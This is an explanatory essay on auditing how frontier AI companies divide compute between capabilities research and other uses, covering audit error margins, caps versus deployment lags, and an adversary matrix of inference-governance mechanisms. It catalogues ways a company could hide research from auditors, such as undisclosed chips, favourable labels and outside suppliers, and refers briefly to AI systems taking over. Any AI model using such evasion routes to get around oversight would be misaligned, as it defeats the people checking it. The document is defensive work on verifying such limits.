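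Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with an invented company, before and after it moves compute out of capabilities research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

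The first two rows together are the company's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. (The 1% is what the published totals imply.)

Real accounts are much less detailed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The invented 19% is therefore not wildly unrealistic, but Anthropic's figures are in dollars instead of chip-hours, and the remainder includes compute for free users. The company says it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate of how much research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. Gan concludes that AI companies don't yet keep the accounts such an audit would need.

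### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies a strong reason to evade the cap. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company made a significant effort to deceive them. They probably mean 6 percentage points of the company's total compute.

That limit holds only if it covers mislabelled work and undisclosed chips together. Suppose a company discloses 500,000 H100s and reports that 15% of their time goes to capabilities research. If another 30,000 of those chips are doing research labelled as something else, the true share is 21%. If the labels are right but 30,000 undisclosed chips are also doing research, it is 19.8%. If both are true, it is 25.5%. An auditor who caught only one of the problems would still understate the share by about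 4.5 or 5.7 points, depending on which one they missed.

No one has tested the estimate yet. The proposal is less than a month old, and no company appears to have tried it. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Research on individual instruments doesn't test the estimate either. An electrical probe can distinguish training from inference on one chip, but no sensor is likely to distinguish a customer's coding agent from a researcher's, and much of the labelling error would come from confusing the two.

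A trial would be fairly easy to design. Two audit teams could classify the same month of jobs separately and compare their totals. The company could also let a third team plant some mislabelled jobs in the log to see how many the auditors catch. Neither test would reveal hidden chips, which the auditor would have to look for in purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills.

### What a 6-point error does to a cap

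If a company reports exactly the permitted share, a 6-point error could hide this much extra research:

| Reported capabilities share | Largest true share | Extra research compute | Extra research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 14% |
| 66%, no cap | 72% | 9% | 4% |

The last column uses the main assumption in Gan's model, that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as rising with compute to the power of 0.45, which gives 16% instead of 18% in the first row if research labour stays the same. If research speed were proportional to compute, the figure in that row would be 40%.

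To be certain that the true share stayed under 15%, a regulator would have to cap the reported share at 9%. An honest company would then lose 40% of the research it should have been allowed to do. If the limit on the true share were 20%, the cap on the reported share would be 14%, and an honest company would lose 30%.

A cap with this error could still slow research considerably. Under the square-root assumption, and ignoring growth in the company's total compute, research that takes a year with 66% of that compute would take 25 months with 15% and 21 months with 21%. The largest undetected error would reduce the added delay from about 13 months to 9. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think even that delay would most likely not be enough to prevent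 AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to prepare stronger rules.

The same error would be far too large for a ban on training. At 40% utilisation, the 30,000 H100s in the example above could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days.

### Misreporting in accounting terms

Financial auditors already deal with most of the ways a company could make its compute figures look better. The table pairs each with a check.

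| Misreporting | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling internal research as customer service or safety work | Compare customer hours with bills, and read a random sample of jobs weighted by compute | Free users, and customers whose text the company doesn't keep |
| Moving work to outside suppliers | Examine payments for data, cloud services and other companies' models | Exchanges without payment |
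| Splitting a deployment among entities | Add up all entities under common control and all that run the same model for the company | Firms that run an open model independently |
| Choosing a favourable unit | Use one conversion table for every company and restate old figures when it changes | Chips that the table doesn't yet include |
| Reporting an unusual period | Require continuous reports that add up to the year's chip-hours | Shifts within a long averaging period |

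The first kind resembles what WorldCom, an American telephone company, did in 2001 and early 2002. It recorded $3.8 billion of real payments for ordinary running costs as investments. WorldCom's internal auditors found the problem after its outside auditor had missed it, which suggests that compute auditors should have a way to hear from a company's own staff.

The boundary between safety research and capabilities research is harder to police because much of the work is both. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2040), proposes requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from compute they count as safety research. Companies would then have little reason to use that compute to make their models more capable, because their competitors would benefit too. The post acknowledges that researchers might avoid using their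 company's best algorithms in safety work if they had to reveal them.

This boundary matters more in Gan's model than other uncertainties about safety research. In one of the main cases, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety work also advances capability may choose a rule with up to 5.9 percentage points more risk of catastrophe than the rule an informed regulator would choose. The model assumes a 75% risk at full speed, so the 5.9-point figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

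Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside suppliers, because a company could use them to reduce its reported research without telling an obvious lie. It could buy training data generated by another firm's models, and the computation would appear in that firm's accounts. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen also propose that each disclosure state that the company hasn't moved research to outside compute.

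The auditor can use payments to set a rough upper limit on this work. If a company paid $100 million for outside data and model access, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the money could have bought at most 50 million chip-hours. That is about 5,700 H100s running for a year, or 1.1% of a fleet of 500,000. The auditor could add all 50 million chip-hours to the company's research share unless the company showed what it had bought.

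Accountants deal with businesses split into several entities through consolidation, which combines the accounts of all companies under common control. The collapse of Enron, an American energy company that used partnerships to keep debts off its books, led regulators to tighten the rules on consolidation. In compute reporting, three subsidiaries that each used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to serve the same model would together exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though none would do so alone. A rule has to specify whether it combines companies by ownership, which suits a cap on a company's research, or by the model they run, which suits a threshold for a deployment.

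The period measured can matter as much as the unit. In 2008 the bank Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before quarterly reports. Similarly, a company that reported only the two weeks after a large training run ended would show an unusually low research share. Continuous reporting prevents this, but the cap also needs a fixed averaging period. Under a 15% cap averaged over a year, a company could use 60% of its compute for research for three months and none for the rest of the year.

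Auditors can cover all these cases with one check: the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period must equal the logged chip-hours plus the idle chip-hours. For 500,000 chips over two weeks, the total is 168 million chip-hours, and a 7% idle share is almost 12 million of them. Unexplained hours would therefore be easiest to record as idle time. Auditors can use a site's power meter to help check whether those chips were really idle.

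### Liability and independence

Supporters of these disclosures expect the law to deter companies from lying in them. Dean and Larsen would first put them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move them into financial reports or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They think a chief executive who faced liability would have the company check its figures much more carefully.

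SB 53 is a weak starting point because it limits penalties to $1 million per violation. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, that would pay for about half an hour. Financial reports are a better place for compute figures because investors can sue over materially false statements and prosecutors can charge executives who knowingly make them.

Liability mainly deters deliberate lies. An executive who chooses the more convenient of two defensible labels for a project hasn't clearly said anything false. Dean and Larsen expect companies to drift towards favourable classifications without explicit deception. They also warn that employees could hide work from their own leadership. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute, but it would prefer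 auditors who have the same access as a privileged employee.

The auditor must also be free to report what it finds. *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two companies negotiated for restrictions on what independent safety auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts to protect confidential information. A compute log would contain many of the companies' secrets, but a compute disclosure contains only a few numbers, so there is little reason to let the company edit the auditor's conclusion.

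Companies have already accepted some auditing in principle. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes, and agreed to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls. The accord sets no rule for how they divide their compute.

### Ansari's adversary matrix

A company under audit has to give its auditor access. Other operators may not, and some have far more resources than a company. In September 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference, considering both kinds of operator. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology, two need integration or scaling up, two need years of research, and one is speculative.

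Only two of the 15 methods count how much inference takes place. One records the tokens in each request, and the other separates cached and reasoning tokens. Measuring the energy of each request is speculative. Most of the 15 do something else, such as filter outputs or restrict which countries can use a model, so the total is a poor guide to whether anyone can measure inference.

Ansari then rated every mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against 12 kinds of opponent, defined by role and resources. For users and deployers (the organisations that run models), the number of adequate mechanisms falls sharply as resources increase:

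| Opponent | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 20 mechanisms, 17 are inadequate against a state-level deployer. The other three are partly effective: attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how much each customer can use. Both forms of token counting are inadequate against deployers of every size, because the deployer produces the counts.

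Most mechanisms fail against a state because it can run models on its own machines, outside the commercial platforms that the mechanisms depend on. A large AI company can do the same with its internal agents. Unlike a state, though, the company is subject to a government that can enter its buildings, question its staff and punish it. The matrix rates only the technical mechanisms, so it is little help in judging how well an audit backed by those powers would work.

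The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement. A second rater assessed the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74, or 0.53 if near misses get no credit. With only seven mechanisms, both figures are very uncertain. The matrix of opponents had no similar check, but a second rater would probably agree with its main conclusion, that an operator who controls the machines can defeat reports from those machines.

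### Models and hardware outside any audit

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run it without telling the developer or a cloud company. Ansari bases the ratings on products from four large providers and treats this kind of use as a limit on what those products can cover. Decentralised networks split one request among machines in several places, so no single operator has a complete record. For a model on a private machine with no outside connection, Ansari sees no option except governing the chips.

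This weakens a per-task threshold most. Sixteen H100s, about the largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered, could run gpt-oss-120b privately. At 5% utilisation, they could generate about 7.6 million answers of 20,000 tokens in a month. If someone used all those answers to try to solve one problem, the compute would not appear in any AI company's accounts.

A partial count may be enough to enforce a cap on frontier research. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so auditing those companies covers most of the activity the cap is meant to slow. Private use of older models adds to the world's inference but doesn't change how much compute a leading company spends on its next model. Small sites also add little capacity. It would take about 9,400 clusters of 16 H100s to equal 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate of world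 capacity.

This defence depends on the rule's purpose. An audit of five companies could support a limit on their research, but it can't measure the country's total compute or how many people use open models for dangerous tasks. The list of companies also needs regular review, because an unaudited company could catch up, perhaps by doing research for an audited one.

### Compute caps or deployment delays

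The main alternative to a compute cap is to restrict which models a company can use for research. A nine-month lag, for example, would let researchers use only models that are at least nine months old, while a freeze would set a maximum capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, judge caps about as good or slightly better, but say this could easily change. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more effect later. They think the options are close enough that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible.

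The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests combining a constant cap with a nine-month lag. The cap delays progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas the lag allows faster progress at first and slows it more once models are very capable. Under the lag, the public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them.

Part of the disagreement is about what has been speeding up AI research. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that limiting the models researchers use would have a large effect. Tadepalli argues that the company also had a strong incentive to increase its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share to less than half and strengthens the case for restricting compute.

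A delay looks easier to audit because the auditor checks dates instead of quantities. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a shorter version, in which a company would give an auditor a hash of each new model's weights. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the company could then use the model only for safety testing. The auditor could confirm the filing date and the model's identity without counting operations.

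But Lifland points out that the auditor would still need to account for all of the company's compute. Customers are allowed to use a new model while researchers aren't, so the auditor has to distinguish customer use from researcher use. It also has to check that researchers aren't using the customer version or another company's newer model. A company could also obey the delay on every chip the auditor knows about while running the new model on chips it never disclosed.
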